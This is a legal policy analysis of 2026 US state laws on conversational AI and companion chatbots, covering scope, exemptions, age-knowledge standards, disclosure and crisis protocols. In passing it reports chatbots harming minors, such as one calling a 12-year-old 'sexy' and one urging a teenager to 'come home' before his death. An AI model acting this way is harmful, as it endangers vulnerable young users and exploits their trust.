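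The laws exempt products that their makers primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by businesses. NetChoice objected that a company serving consumers and businesses with the same model could not be sure whether it qualified. A phone company's help bot is a commercial tool, but members of the public use it, so CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked Hawaii to also exempt bots that a business uses only for customer service or to give information about its products.

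Nebraska's AM2094 contains a similar customer-service exemption. Colorado's House adopted a broader one, for any chatbot "primarily designed" to help with shopping, payments, deliveries, returns or customer support. The House also tied the exemption for business products to particular purposes, such as productivity, training and technical assistance.

A chatbot that a business uses "solely for internal purposes" is also exempt. This exemption adds little, because a system that only employees can use is not accessible to the general public anyway. Because of the word "solely", it would not cover a bot that a business gave to both its staff and its customers.

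Read literally, the exemption for voice assistants might cover a general chatbot because one of its functions is to answer spoken commands. The exemption applies to software that works as a "voice-activated virtual assistant for a consumer electronic device". Phones are consumer electronic devices, as are the smart speakers most people would think of first, and Gemini can act as the voice assistant on a phone. Nebraska's exemption for internal tools contains the word "solely", and those for developer tools and business products contain "primarily", but the voice-assistant exemption has no such limit.

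A court might well reject that reading, since it would exempt much of what the law was meant to regulate. California's SB 243 leaves less room for the argument because its equivalent exemption is for stand-alone devices that do not sustain a relationship with the user across several conversations and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response.

Colorado's House extended the voice exemption to assistants that users activate by text, but attached the same conditions that apply to chatbots limited to narrow topics. These include that the assistant "cannot" generate sexually explicit output. This requirement is hard to meet for a general model, because users often find ways around a company's restrictions.

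Colorado also added its own exemptions. It exempted video game chatbots that talk only about the game, and added a similar rule for theme parks. The game exemption would not have applied to Hero, who came from a game, because Juliana Peralta's conversations with him ranged far beyond the game. The House also exempted certain services used in health care, and school tools that are not designed to simulate emotional companionship. These changes covered several of the products NetChoice had listed in Hawaii.

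### Chatbots inside other applications

The remaining exemption has caused the most dispute. It covers a feature inside another application, web interface or program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". The quoted words could describe either the feature or the application that contains it.

Suppose a company adds a chatbot to a photo-editing app. If the words describe the app, the chatbot is exempt, because a photo editor is not a conversational AI service. The company would then have no duties under the law, even if the chatbot talked with a child for hours about any subject. If the words describe the chatbot, it is exempt only if it is not itself a conversational AI service, so the law would still cover an open-ended chatbot.

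Two common rules for interpreting statutes favour the first reading. Courts usually attach a qualifying phrase to the nearest noun it can sensibly describe, which here is the program containing the feature. They also try to avoid readings that leave a clause without effect, and if the phrase described the feature, the clause would exclude only things that already aren't conversational AI services.

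The phrase is useful if it describes the application that contains the chatbot, because it then prevents a company like Character Technologies from claiming the exemption for each character as a mere feature of its app. The app is itself a conversational AI service, so the characters inside it are not exempt.

There are still arguments for the narrower reading. Legislatures sometimes include a redundant clause to reassure people, and courts often interpret exemptions from consumer protection laws narrowly. A judge might also doubt that legislators worried about children's conversations with chatbots meant to leave out chatbots inside apps that children already use. But an attorney general would have to persuade the court to reject the more natural reading of the sentence.

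### Google's request in Hawaii

In February, Google asked Hawaii's committees to strike wording from the main definition in the original bill, the Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026). That wording covered any system "integrated into" a social media platform or another application, or operating "in conjunction with" one. The same definition contained the exemption for embedded features.

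In its letter, Google reasoned that many integrated systems "wouldn't be appropriately covered by this bill". It gave two examples: Google Maps, which uses generative AI to help people discover places, and Gemini in Google Docs, which can summarise a long document. Neither function much resembles Juliana's conversations with Hero, and an hourly reminder that a document summary came from a machine would make little sense.

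But the two examples don't show that the change was necessary. Even with the disputed words, an integrated system was covered only if it "primarily" simulated human conversation. Summarising a document is a different task, and the Maps feature could probably also use the exemption for narrow topics. Google had a better case if regulators were likely to focus on the chat window where a person asks for the summary. The amendment would have made more difference to open-ended chatbots in social media and messaging apps, which Google's letter did not mention.

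The Senate did not make the change Google wanted. CTIA's 17 March letter to the House committee quoted the definition with the words about integrated systems still in it.

At the committee's hearing the next day, Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for openness and accountability in generative AI, supported the bill but objected that it exempted applications integrated into others. He argued that this exemption would apply to both Gemini and Meta AI.

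This was an overstatement for Gemini, because Google offers it as a standalone app and website. The embedded-feature exemption could apply to Gemini in Docs, but not to the product most people mean by the name. Jaisimha's claim was better supported for Meta AI, which many people use inside Instagram or a Meta messaging app. A messaging app carries conversations between people and doesn't primarily simulate them, so it is not a conversational AI service. If the disputed phrase describes the containing application, Meta AI is exempt there. Meta also offers the assistant as a separate app, which would not be exempt, so a child could be protected when using Meta AI in that app but not when having the same conversation with it in a messaging app.

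The words that Google wanted to remove were the best answer to Jaisimha's objection. If the exemption covered every chatbot inside an ordinary app, the express inclusion of systems "integrated into" other applications would have had almost no effect. A court could have relied on this to read the exemption more narrowly. That argument was available in Hawaii but not in Nebraska, where the definition never mentioned integrated systems. Removing the words in Hawaii would have strengthened the exemption for Meta AI and similar chatbots, whatever Google intended for Maps and Docs.

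### Hawaii's switch to AI companions

Hawaii's legislators eventually dropped the whole definition. The conference draft, in which negotiators from the two chambers settled their differences, has the same title as the original bill, the Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026). But it applies only to AI companions, and a system counts as one only if its maker designed it to simulate a relationship in all three of the following ways:

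- It retains information about earlier conversations and the user's preferences, in order to personalise the interaction and encourage further use.
- It asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user.
- It sustains an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

This wording closely follows New York's 2025 law on AI companions. The conditions are joined by "and", so a system that meets only two of them is outside the law. A company could therefore avoid the law by removing one feature, such as the chatbot's memory of past conversations, even though a lonely teenager might still use the chatbot every evening.

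The condition about emotional questions is likely to cause the most argument. Most chatbots write only after the user has written something, so an operator could claim that none of their questions is unprompted. The rest of the clause, about going beyond a direct response, weakens this claim. If a user asks for help with an essay and the chatbot adds "Are you feeling lonely tonight?", the question goes beyond a direct response even though it appears in a reply. The case is less clear when a user mentions being sad and the chatbot asks why, because the question is emotional but also an ordinary response to what the user wrote.

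The regulator would also have to show that the system was designed to behave this way. An occasional question about a user's feelings would hardly be enough. The company's instructions to its model, its marketing and its internal tests could all be relevant, and the company would hold most of that evidence.

The switch removed the old exemptions and the problem of embedded chatbots. The final text covers an AI companion whether it is inside a messaging app or has its own app. But most general assistants now probably fall outside the text, wherever people use them. Google wrote in its letter that it had developed Gemini's safeguards for minors to help prevent "the simulation of human-like relationships". If the safeguards work as described, Gemini is not an AI companion for minors.

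The final text was narrower than some of the bill's critics wanted. In March, Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, whose colleague Sam Hiner had criticised the bill to Transformer, asked the House committee to define AI companion systems as well as conversational AI services. He said companion systems posed particular risks to minors, and he also asked for stricter rules from another bill, HB 1782. The legislature adopted a companion definition but removed the broader category. The final scope was closer to the position of CTIA, which had wanted to limit the bill to chatbots likely to cause the harms that legislators had identified. The testimony does not show whose request led to the change.

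There is a reasonable argument for focusing on companion chatbots. Their makers set out to create an emotional bond, which was central to the complaints about Character.AI, and a narrow law spares businesses that run ordinary help bots. But people also confide in general assistants, and a definition limited to systems designed for companionship would probably leave those conversations out. Jaisimha cited research that OpenAI released in October 2025, which found that 1.2 million users, or 0.15 percent, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same number showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The Imua Alliance, a Hawaii group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, reminded the same committee of a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had coached a teenager on methods of self-harm before his death.

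The opening of the final text still describes a wider aim. It refers to unsafe design in "conversational and companion-style" systems and gives examples of young people relying on AI for mental health advice. A court could use this passage to interpret an unclear phrase but is unlikely to use it to replace the three conditions.

### Colorado's narrower exemption

Colorado kept the broad category and tried to narrow the embedded-feature exemption instead. HB 1263 originally contained the same exemption as Nebraska's bill. By 20 April the House had deleted it, so Gemini in Docs and Meta AI in Instagram would have been covered only if they met the general definition and no other exemption applied. On 5 May a Senate committee restored a narrower version in amendment L.019 (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, 2026).

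L.019 again exempts a feature within another application, but it adds two limits that the original text lacked. The exemption does not cover products designed to "simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction", or features of a social media platform. The social media limit addresses the situation that had worried the Transparency Coalition in Hawaii.

L.019 repeats the earlier ambiguity. Its limits follow the words "that is not", which may describe either the feature or the application containing it. If they describe the feature, Meta AI in Instagram loses the exemption because it is a feature of a social media platform. But the amendment also denies the exemption to any conversational AI service, so on this reading it would still exempt only products that the law wouldn't cover anyway.

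If the words describe the containing application, the exemption covers Gemini in Docs. But the limit on social media then doesn't apply to Meta AI in Instagram, at least on a literal reading, because Instagram is a social media platform and not a feature of one. A court might apply the limit on social media to the chatbot and the limit on conversational AI services to the application. That seems to be what the drafters wanted, but it requires the same two words to refer to different things in one sentence.

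The result also depends on what counts as a social media platform, a definition L.019 takes from an existing Colorado statute. The part of that statute reproduced by Counsel Stack excludes several kinds of service, including those that a company's employees use to communicate with each other. A chatbot in a workplace messaging tool would therefore not lose the exemption on this ground. It is less clear whether consumer messaging apps count as social media platforms, since some people use them mainly for private chats and others for large public groups.

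L.019 made two smaller changes to the exemptions. A school tool no longer had to be "narrowly tailored", although it still had to serve specific and limited purposes. A voice or text assistant would now lose its exemption for being able to "encourage" dialogue about suicide or self-harm, rather than for being able to "maintain" it. Under the old wording, an assistant might have lost its exemption for continuing to talk to a distressed person while directing them to help. The new wording sensibly distinguishes that from encouraging such dialogue, but it also makes the exemption easier to get.

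The committee adopted L.019 without objection, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Three days later the full Senate passed the bill on second reading with the committee's amendments and four more from the floor. At least part of L.019 appears to have survived, since the official summary of the enacted law repeats the amendment's definition of an operator, which includes anyone who "offers" a chatbot to a consumer.

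The summary does not list the exemptions, so it is not evidence that the embedded-feature clause survived the floor amendments unchanged. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) has since explained that Rules 2 and 8 of its draft are meant to clarify the exemptions. The enacted definition therefore has exemptions, but this does not establish that they include L.019's wording.

### Five products compared

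The table applies the definitions to five products. It uses LB 1185 as introduced, with AM2094's customer service exemption, for Nebraska, the House text of 20 April as amended by L.019 for Colorado, and the conference draft for Hawaii. Later changes in Nebraska or Colorado could alter some of the answers. California's SB 243 applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. It has no general exemption for embedded chatbots, but it excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance.

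| Product | Nebraska | Colorado | Hawaii | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone Gemini app | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably outside | Doubtful |
| Gemini in Google Docs | Probably outside | Probably outside | Outside | Probably outside |
| Meta AI in a messaging app | Doubtful, probably exempt | Doubtful | Probably outside | Doubtful |
| Character.AI | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
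| A shop's help bot | Exempt | Exempt | Outside | Exempt |

The standalone Gemini app is open to the public and converses on almost any subject. It probably falls within the Nebraska and Colorado definitions, unless Google can rely on the exemption for voice assistants or persuade a court that the app is primarily a productivity tool. In California, Gemini's ability to hold a long personal conversation favours coverage, even if Google built it for other purposes. Google could argue that its safeguards prevent Gemini from meeting social needs in the way the law describes, at least for minors. The productivity exemption is a weaker defence because it covers only bots used solely for the listed purposes, and people use Gemini for much else.

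Gemini in Docs is easier to classify. It helps people write and understand documents, so it probably does not primarily simulate conversation. Even if it did, the Nebraska and Colorado exemptions for embedded features would probably apply, since Docs is neither a chatbot nor a social media platform. The classification could change if Google let people use the panel in Docs as a general chatbot. A student could then have a conversation there that the law would cover if it took place in the Gemini app. Google would also find it harder to claim California's exemption for productivity tools.

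Meta AI in a messaging app is the most uncertain case. In Nebraska, coverage depends on the disputed phrase, and the more natural reading exempts Meta AI. In Colorado, coverage also depends on whether the messaging app is a social media platform. Under Hawaii's final text, the assistant's location in a messaging app is irrelevant, but a general assistant that mainly answers questions is probably not designed to simulate a lasting relationship. A companion character in the same app would be more likely to be covered. Location is also irrelevant in California, where coverage depends on how well the assistant can meet a user's social needs.

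Character.AI is clearly covered by three of the laws. Its main purpose is conversation with characters, it is open to the public, and people can form lasting relationships with the characters. Hawaii's law is slightly less certain to cover it because of the three conditions. Hero sustained a personal dialogue with Juliana, but a regulator would still need evidence that Character.AI was designed to retain information about users and to ask unprompted emotional questions. This would reopen the old dispute over whether users or the company's model shape the characters, and the company could add that many characters never ask such questions.

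A clothing shop's help bot that only deals with sizes, orders and returns falls outside all four laws. Hawaii's final text excludes it without a special exemption, because the bot isn't designed to simulate a relationship. If the shop gave the bot a friendly personality and invited teenagers to chat with it about their lives, it would probably lose its exemption in Nebraska and California, which exempt a bot only if it is used solely for customer service or another listed purpose. It might keep its exemption in Colorado, as long as it was still primarily designed to help people shop.

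## When a user counts as a minor

Even if a law covers a chatbot, a child gets the protections for minors only if the child counts as an account holder or user and the operator's knowledge of the child's age meets the law's standard. Several of the bills don't count a 13-year-old who never signs in as an account holder or user. If the child signs in with a false birth date, the operator's knowledge will often fall short of the standard.

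### Guests and account holders

The Arizona, Nebraska and Idaho bills protect minors only if they are account holders, while Hawaii's original bill also covered guests and people with temporary accounts. In its February letter, Google gave one reason for deleting guests from the definition. It said covering them "isn't workable" because an operator could meet the bill's requirements only for someone who had logged in. The letter is in the packet headed by the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs.

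Some duties depend on an account. Parents can't manage settings without one, and an operator usually learns a user's age from the account. But a company can stop its chatbot from producing sexual images for a guest, and it can remind a guest at timed intervals that the chatbot is a machine. The knowledge standard already protected operators, who owed the special duties only to users they knew or were reasonably certain were minors. For those duties, Google's amendment would have mattered mainly when an operator knew a guest's age, for example because she had told the chatbot she was 13.

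The amendment also affected adults, because Hawaii's bill used the same definition for its general duties. The final text, Act 248, which the governor signed on 14 July 2026, defines a user as a person who "has or generates an account or profile". An operator's crisis protocol must respond to "user prompts" about suicide or self-harm so, read literally, the act does not require an operator to refer suicidal guests, who have no account or profile, to a hotline. Guests do keep one protection, since an operator must disclose that an AI companion is not human if a reasonable person would think it was.

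Most operators would probably run the same crisis protocol for everyone, since switching it off for guests would save little and be hard to defend. The attorney general could also argue that a company creates a "profile" for a guest if it stores information about her between visits. But the definition refers to a profile that someone has or generates to use the companion, which fits registration better than tracking.

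Hawaii's final text matched Google's request on guests. Legislators had by then rewritten the bill around AI companions, and the hearing records do not show who persuaded them on guests. They did not accept all of Google's requests, since they kept the hourly reminders that Google had wanted to make less frequent.

### What the operator must know

Act 248 applies the duties towards minors when an operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. An operator has actual knowledge if, for example, a parent sets up an account and enters the child's age. Reasonable certainty is a looser test, and neither Hawaii's act nor Arizona's bill defines it. It would presumably cover a user who registered as an adult but keeps talking about her seventh-grade teacher and her thirteenth birthday. One question about algebra homework would hardly be enough, because parents and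 tutors ask such questions too.

Arizona's definition of a minor already contained this test, but the Legislature's final version of HB 2311, later vetoed, banned unpredictable rewards only if the operator "knows" that an account holder is a minor. That wording may have made this duty harder to trigger than the others.

Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance identified the standard's main weakness in his March testimony, in the packet headed by the Hawaii State Department of Education. An operator that never asks users their age, and ignores signs of it in conversations, could plausibly claim that it was never reasonably certain of anyone's age. A court might not accept that excuse from a company that had deliberately avoided finding out. But the bill did not require operators to ask, and a company that doesn't ask leaves little evidence of what it knew.

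Tobin wanted the duties to apply when an operator "should reasonably know in the course of business" that a user is a minor. Under this standard, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, the law treats a company as knowing what a careful company in its position would have found out. He argued that it would hold operators responsible for information they "reasonably could and should have obtained". His example was a service that many minors use and whose own data shows patterns typical of minors. That evidence would make it harder for the operator to justify not investigating, even though it would not prove that any particular user was a child.

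### The privacy objection

The Chamber of Progress's argument that age checks invade users' privacy also came up over HB 1782, the stricter Hawaii bill that Tobin preferred. That bill would have required "reasonable and proportionate age assurance measures". Age assurance means any method of finding out a user's age, from asking for a birth date to scanning a face. In its comments, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) objected that the bill called for respect for privacy but did not specify which measures companies should use.

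The privacy objection is stronger against some versions of Tobin's standard than others. A company that already analyses conversations to personalise its replies would not have to collect more information to notice that a user is probably 13. But Tobin also wanted to hold companies responsible for information they could have obtained, and a cautious company might respond by checking everyone's identity. A legislature could limit the standard to information a company already has, which would answer much of the objection but would also reward companies for keeping less information about their users.

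CCIA also suggested protecting only children under 13, in line with the federal law on children's online privacy. It reasoned that a 16-year-old researching a school project needs a wider range of material than a 7-year-old playing games. That is a fair reason for treating teenagers differently from small children, but not for denying them protection. Juliana Peralta was 13 and Sewell Setzer was 14, so neither would have been covered.

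Hawaii's HB 1782 would have made companies restrict minors' access to systems that posed a "material risk of harm". The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General warned in its *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026) that this definition might not give companies enough notice of which systems it covered.

Hawaii's legislators kept the original knowledge standard in SB 3001, and wrote in the final text's findings that AI regulation should "proactively avoid" making companies collect identity documents to verify age. An operator could cite that passage to argue that the act imposes no duty to check ages. The passage does not rule out less intrusive methods, but the act does not require them.

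Arizona's legislators added much more detailed privacy rules to HB 2311. An operator could not have required government identification, facial recognition or facial age estimation just to find out whether someone was a minor. If it voluntarily offered such a check, it would also have had to offer an equivalent alternative that protected privacy. Each year it would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed or anonymised the data it collected for compliance. But the bill did not require operators to check ages, so the easiest way to comply was to collect nothing, the behaviour Tobin had warned about.

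### Colorado's duty to estimate

Colorado requires operators to find out or estimate users' ages. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's HB 1263 used the familiar trigger, an operator that "knows or has reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. The House version of 20 April kept that trigger but required operators to use "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods to "estimate or obtain" the age of account holders or users. The official summary of the enacted law confirms that the duty covers both account holders and other users, so an operator cannot avoid it by letting people chat without an account.

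According to the enacted law's summary, the trigger is that an operator "knows" a user is a minor. The summary does not mention "reasonable certainty", but summaries often shorten legal tests, so the Senate may not have removed that phrase. Either way, the duty to estimate age produces evidence, and an operator whose own system labels a user as 13 will struggle to deny that it knew the user was a minor.

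It is less clear how good the estimate has to be. A company could argue that asking for a birth date is "generally accepted", since so many websites do it. The word "obtain" in the House version supported that argument, because a company that asks for a birth date does obtain an age. But the summary of the enacted law and the final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), refer only to estimating. The fiscal note adds that an estimate of the user's "age range" is enough. If the final wording matches these descriptions, the attorney general could argue that a company must do more than accept the date a child types. There is good reason to want more, because users could easily get past Character.AI's age limit by lying.

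The House version of HB 1263 set no minimum accuracy, but an earlier Colorado General Assembly bill on social media defined an age assurance system as one designed to identify minors with at least 95 percent accuracy. How strict that standard is depends on how the state measures accuracy. If 4 percent of a service's users were minors, a system that labelled everyone an adult would be right 96 percent of the time without identifying any of the minors.

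A better test would require 95 percent accuracy for minors and adults separately. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. A system that just passed would miss 5,000 minors and wrongly label 45,000 adults as minors. Almost a third of the people labelled as minors would be adults, and many of those adults would want a way to prove their age. So even with a fairly accurate age estimate, the operator may still have to check identity documents, unless it accepts that some adults will get the children's version.

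### California's device signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) relies on the device rather than the chatbot to identify a user's age group. Parents enter a child's age when they first set up a phone, tablet or laptop, and the device sends apps the user's age bracket, which is one of four. According to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*, Google, Meta, Snap and OpenAI supported the act, which does not require photo identification. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

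The act also covers companies that choose not to know a user's age. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 2023 explains that a developer that receives an age signal legally has actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it "willfully disregards" the signal. This leaves companies much less room to avoid duties that depend on strict proof of knowledge. Another Californian bill, SB 300, would have applied the duties to minors when an operator had "actual knowledge" of a user's age, according to the committee's analysis of that bill. That standard alone would have given operators a reason not to ask, but with the signal it would have covered every child whose device reported the right age.

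SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026 and removed the clauses of SB 243 that applied only if an operator knew a user was a minor. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) published, requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give all users the protections for children. To determine age, they can use the device signal or, if that isn't enough, a separate age determination under the state's Health and Safety Code. The main protections apply from 1 July 2027.

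An operator that applies the children's settings to every user does not have to check ages at first. But those settings include time limits and restrictions on the chatbot's memory, which the operator may relax only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is not a child. Uncertainty about age therefore favours the child here, whereas in the other states it favours the operator. Adults who want the limits removed lose some privacy as a result.

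AB 2023, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, was a parallel bill to SB 1119. In early August, Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the two together and described both as requiring "user age verification". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that its amendments to AB 2023 matched those recently made to SB 1119. Wicks was also one of SB 1119's three authors, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. The enacted text of SB 1119 is therefore the best guide to the age rules both bills were meant to create.

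Colorado passed its own device law in 2026, which requires certain operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup (Colorado General Assembly, *Age Attestation on Computing Devices*, 2026). Legislators wrote in the act that they wanted to avoid "invasive identity verification methods". A chatbot operator in Colorado could reasonably argue that relying on this age information is a commercially reasonable way to estimate age.

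Under this arrangement, Google has to collect ages and pass them on as the maker of Android, and it receives them as an app developer. Arizona's final bill would have ruled out enforcing its chatbot rules this way, because the bill could not be interpreted as requiring operating systems or app stores to check ages for an operator.

### One child under five rules

Suppose a 13-year-old uses a companion chatbot that all of these laws cover. She first tries it as a guest. Then she opens an account with a false birth date that makes her 21, and later switches to an account her parents set up with her real age. The table shows when she gets the protections for minors, such as limits on sexual content. It uses the Arizona, Nebraska and Idaho bills as introduced and assumes the Colorado and California rules have taken effect.

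| Rule | Guest | False birth date | Supervised account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Nebraska and Idaho bills | No | Only if other evidence makes the operator reasonably certain | Yes |
| Hawaii's Act 248 | No | Only if other evidence makes the operator reasonably certain | Yes |
| "Should reasonably know" | If a careful operator would have noticed, and the law covers guests | If a careful operator would have noticed | Yes |
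| Colorado's HB 1263 | If the operator's estimate identifies her as a minor | If the operator's estimate identifies her as a minor | Yes |
| California's SB 1119 | If the device signal or fallback identifies her, or the operator protects everyone | Same as for a guest | Yes |

If she uses the chatbot as a guest, she could give her age in her first message and still get none of these protections under the first two rules. In Colorado, the operator must try to estimate her age, but a few anonymous messages may not reveal much. California's rule works best if she uses an app on a phone her parents set up. It is less certain to work on a website, because apps request the signal when someone downloads and launches them. Without a signal, the operator would have to use the fallback or give her the same protections as everyone else.

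In Hawaii, the false birth date helps the operator, which can cite it as a reason for thinking she was an adult. If she later writes about her middle school, the operator may become reasonably certain that she is a minor, but only if it notices. Arizona's final bill applied the limits on sexual content to all account holders, so less depended on her honesty. In California, a signal from her own phone would override the date she typed, but a signal from her father's tablet would be wrong too if she borrowed it. SB 1119 partly accounts for such errors by requiring operators that allow children to publish how they identify users who are "likely to be a child" and what they then do.

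With the supervised account, the operator knows her age and the protections apply everywhere, but her parents' options still vary by state. The Arizona, Nebraska and Idaho bills guarantee account tools only to parents of children under 13, so her parents would get them only "as appropriate based on relevant risks", in the words of Arizona's bill. Hawaii requires tools for the parents of any user the operator knows to be a minor. In California, her parents could also relax the default limits, which would stay fixed if no parent had linked an account to hers.

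## What operators must do

Hawaii's Act 248 gives operators some duties towards every user of an AI companion, and stricter ones towards users they know, or are reasonably certain, are minors. The table compares the requests in Google's letters with the first Senate draft and the enacted version of the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Google's request | First Senate draft | Act 248 |
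|---|---|---|
| Remind minors every three hours instead of every hour | Three hours | One hour |
| Delete the protocol for preventing self-harm content | Deleted | None, though annual reports must describe a similar protocol |
| Delete the warning that a chatbot may not suit minors | Deleted | None |
| Delete the notice of the operator's duty of care and liability | Deleted | None |
| Amend the clause on parental tools | Tools for parents where the risks justify them | Tools for parents of all known minors |
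| Give companies a year to prepare | Duties start in July 2027 | Duties start on approval |
| Define "targeted advertising" narrowly (March) | Ban on using minors' data, with no definition | No ban and no definition |

The first Senate draft contained much of what Google had asked for in February. In *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), the committees said they wanted to remove "duplicative and vague provisions" and bring the bill closer to other states' laws. Google had given similar reasons, and no other witness in the February packet had requested the longer interval or the three deletions. Google's letter is therefore a plausible source of these changes, but the committees did not credit any witness in their report and may have reached the same view themselves.

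The same draft removed the words about systems "integrated into" other platforms, so Google did get that change in the Senate. CTIA's March letter was out of date because it quoted those words as part of the bill.

### Telling users they are talking to AI

An operator must give clear notice that a companion is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. It must tell known minors even if no reasonable person would be misled, and can do so with a permanently visible disclaimer. Without that disclaimer, it must tell them at the start of each session and at least once an hour after that, with a reminder to take a break.

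An operator that keeps a label above the chat can skip the hourly reminder. It never has to interrupt a child or suggest a break, however long the conversation lasts. The original version of *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) already offered this choice, so Google's request mattered only for operators that preferred reminders to a label.

A child who chats for two and a half hours without stopping would see two reminders under an hourly rule and none under a three-hour rule. Google argued for consistency with California and New York, and did not claim that hourly reminders were harmful or ineffective. The House kept the Senate's three-hour interval, but negotiators from the two chambers restored the hourly one in late April. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep* (2026) gives no reason for the change.

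The Senate's version of the stricter HB 1782, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence for the Protection of Minors* (2026), also used the three-hour interval that industry supported. But it didn't allow a permanent label as an alternative, so every operator would have had to repeat the disclosure.

Disclosure may do little for a child who already knows she is talking to a machine. Hawaii's State Council on Mental Health supported the disclosure rule in the March packet headed by the Hawaii State Department of Education, but warned that the distinction between chatbot and person "may become less meaningful" as distress intensifies. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance wrote in the same packet that people harmed by AI companions consistently say they know a chatbot is not sentient but still feel that it is an emotional partner. He gave no figures, so his account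 is weaker evidence than a survey.

The original bill also required two warnings to all users, one that the chatbot might not be suitable for minors and one describing the operator's "duty of care and liability" under the law. Google called both clauses "unclear". This was a fair criticism of the second, because the bill did not mention a duty of care anywhere else and an operator could not have known what to write. The first was easy enough to understand, though it did not specify when the warning should appear. Legislators could have added that instead of deleting the clause.

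### Responding to messages about suicide

Act 248 requires operators to have a protocol for responding when users write about suicide or self-harm. Operators must make reasonable efforts to refer these users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. They must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm. The act does not define these methods or specify what to do with the results, so an operator could find that a user's risk was rising and still respond with the same hotline number.

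Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from passing as a human while a user is seeking help in a crisis. They must not cause a companion to indicate that it is designed to provide professional mental health care. This second rule originally covered only explicit claims that an operator had caused "knowingly or intentionally", but it became stronger during the session.

The state's consumer protection office objected to the words about intent because Hawaii's law on unfair and deceptive practices does not require proof of intent (letter in the April packet headed by the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General). The House Judiciary Committee deleted those words, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026). The final text also dropped the word "explicitly". A character called "Doctor" that offered therapy sessions would now probably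 break the rule even if it never claimed to be a professional.

The original bill contained a second protocol to prevent the chatbot itself from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Google objected, in its letter in the packet headed by the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, that this was "duplicative" of the response protocol and "not technically feasible". It added that its products would not respond if it identified a prompt or output that broke its rules.

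The response protocol applies when a user raises the subject. The prevention protocol would also have covered a chatbot that brought up suicide unprompted, or that explained a method of self-harm in answer to a seemingly harmless question.

The clause required operators only to adopt and maintain a protocol. Google's point about feasibility would have been strong if the clause had required them to prevent every such message. Aidgentic, the small company that opposed the bill, noted in the same packet that people can still get around the safeguards of models on which companies have spent billions. California's SB 243 has a similar protocol requirement, according to the Imua Alliance's testimony in the Hawaii State Department of Education packet. Google asked Hawaii to delete the requirement, even though it cited the California law as a reason for less frequent reminders.

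The deletion left the act with no clause on companions encouraging users to injure themselves. Operators must, however, take reasonable measures to stop a companion from encouraging a user to seriously injure another person, a duty the conference committee added. Each operator's annual report must also cover its protocols to prohibit responses "promoting suicidal ideation or actions or self-harm", but an operator with no such protocols could presumably report that it had none.

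The act does not limit the response protocol to referrals, so the attorney general could still argue that a protocol is inadequate if it allows the chatbot to encourage suicide. That argument is strongest if the user has already mentioned suicide. Content filters can also miss indirect language. A chatbot encouraged Sewell Setzer to "come home", a phrase that would be harmless in most conversations.

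California's legislature passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or sexually explicit interactions with a child. A company would have had to establish that its product was safe enough for children before offering it to them.

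### Sexual content

For known minors, operators in Hawaii must take reasonable measures to prevent three kinds of output:

- visual material of sexually explicit conduct
- direct statements that the user should engage in such conduct
- statements that sexually objectify the user

The attorney general's department advised in February that the bill's rules on explicit conduct were less open to constitutional challenge than its other parts. The bill defined explicit conduct, and states have more power to shield minors from sexual material than from other speech. The department cited *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that upheld a Texas age-verification law. The department considered "sexually objectify" too vague, and legislators adopted the definition it suggested: sexual comments directed at the user's body or appearance.

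William Caron, who supported the bill as a private citizen, cited legislative briefings about a chatbot that called a 12-year-old Hawaii girl "serious and sexy" and "too damn tempting". The first remark probably falls within the definition. The second is less certain, because an operator could argue that it does not refer to her body or appearance.

Written sexual role-play is a larger gap. A chatbot could describe a sexual encounter between two characters in detail without producing an image, telling the child to do anything or commenting on her body. HB 1782 would have closed this gap by covering written and audio content that "depicts or describes sexual conduct", but it might also have blocked some frank answers to teenagers' questions about sex.

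### Simulated attachment

The original bill required operators to take reasonable measures against statements that would lead a reasonable person to think a chatbot was human. It gave three examples: claims of being sentient or human, statements that "simulate emotional dependence", and romantic or sexual innuendo. In its February letter, Google praised the bill for addressing "romantic or sentient personas", and none of the eight amendments it proposed would have changed this clause.

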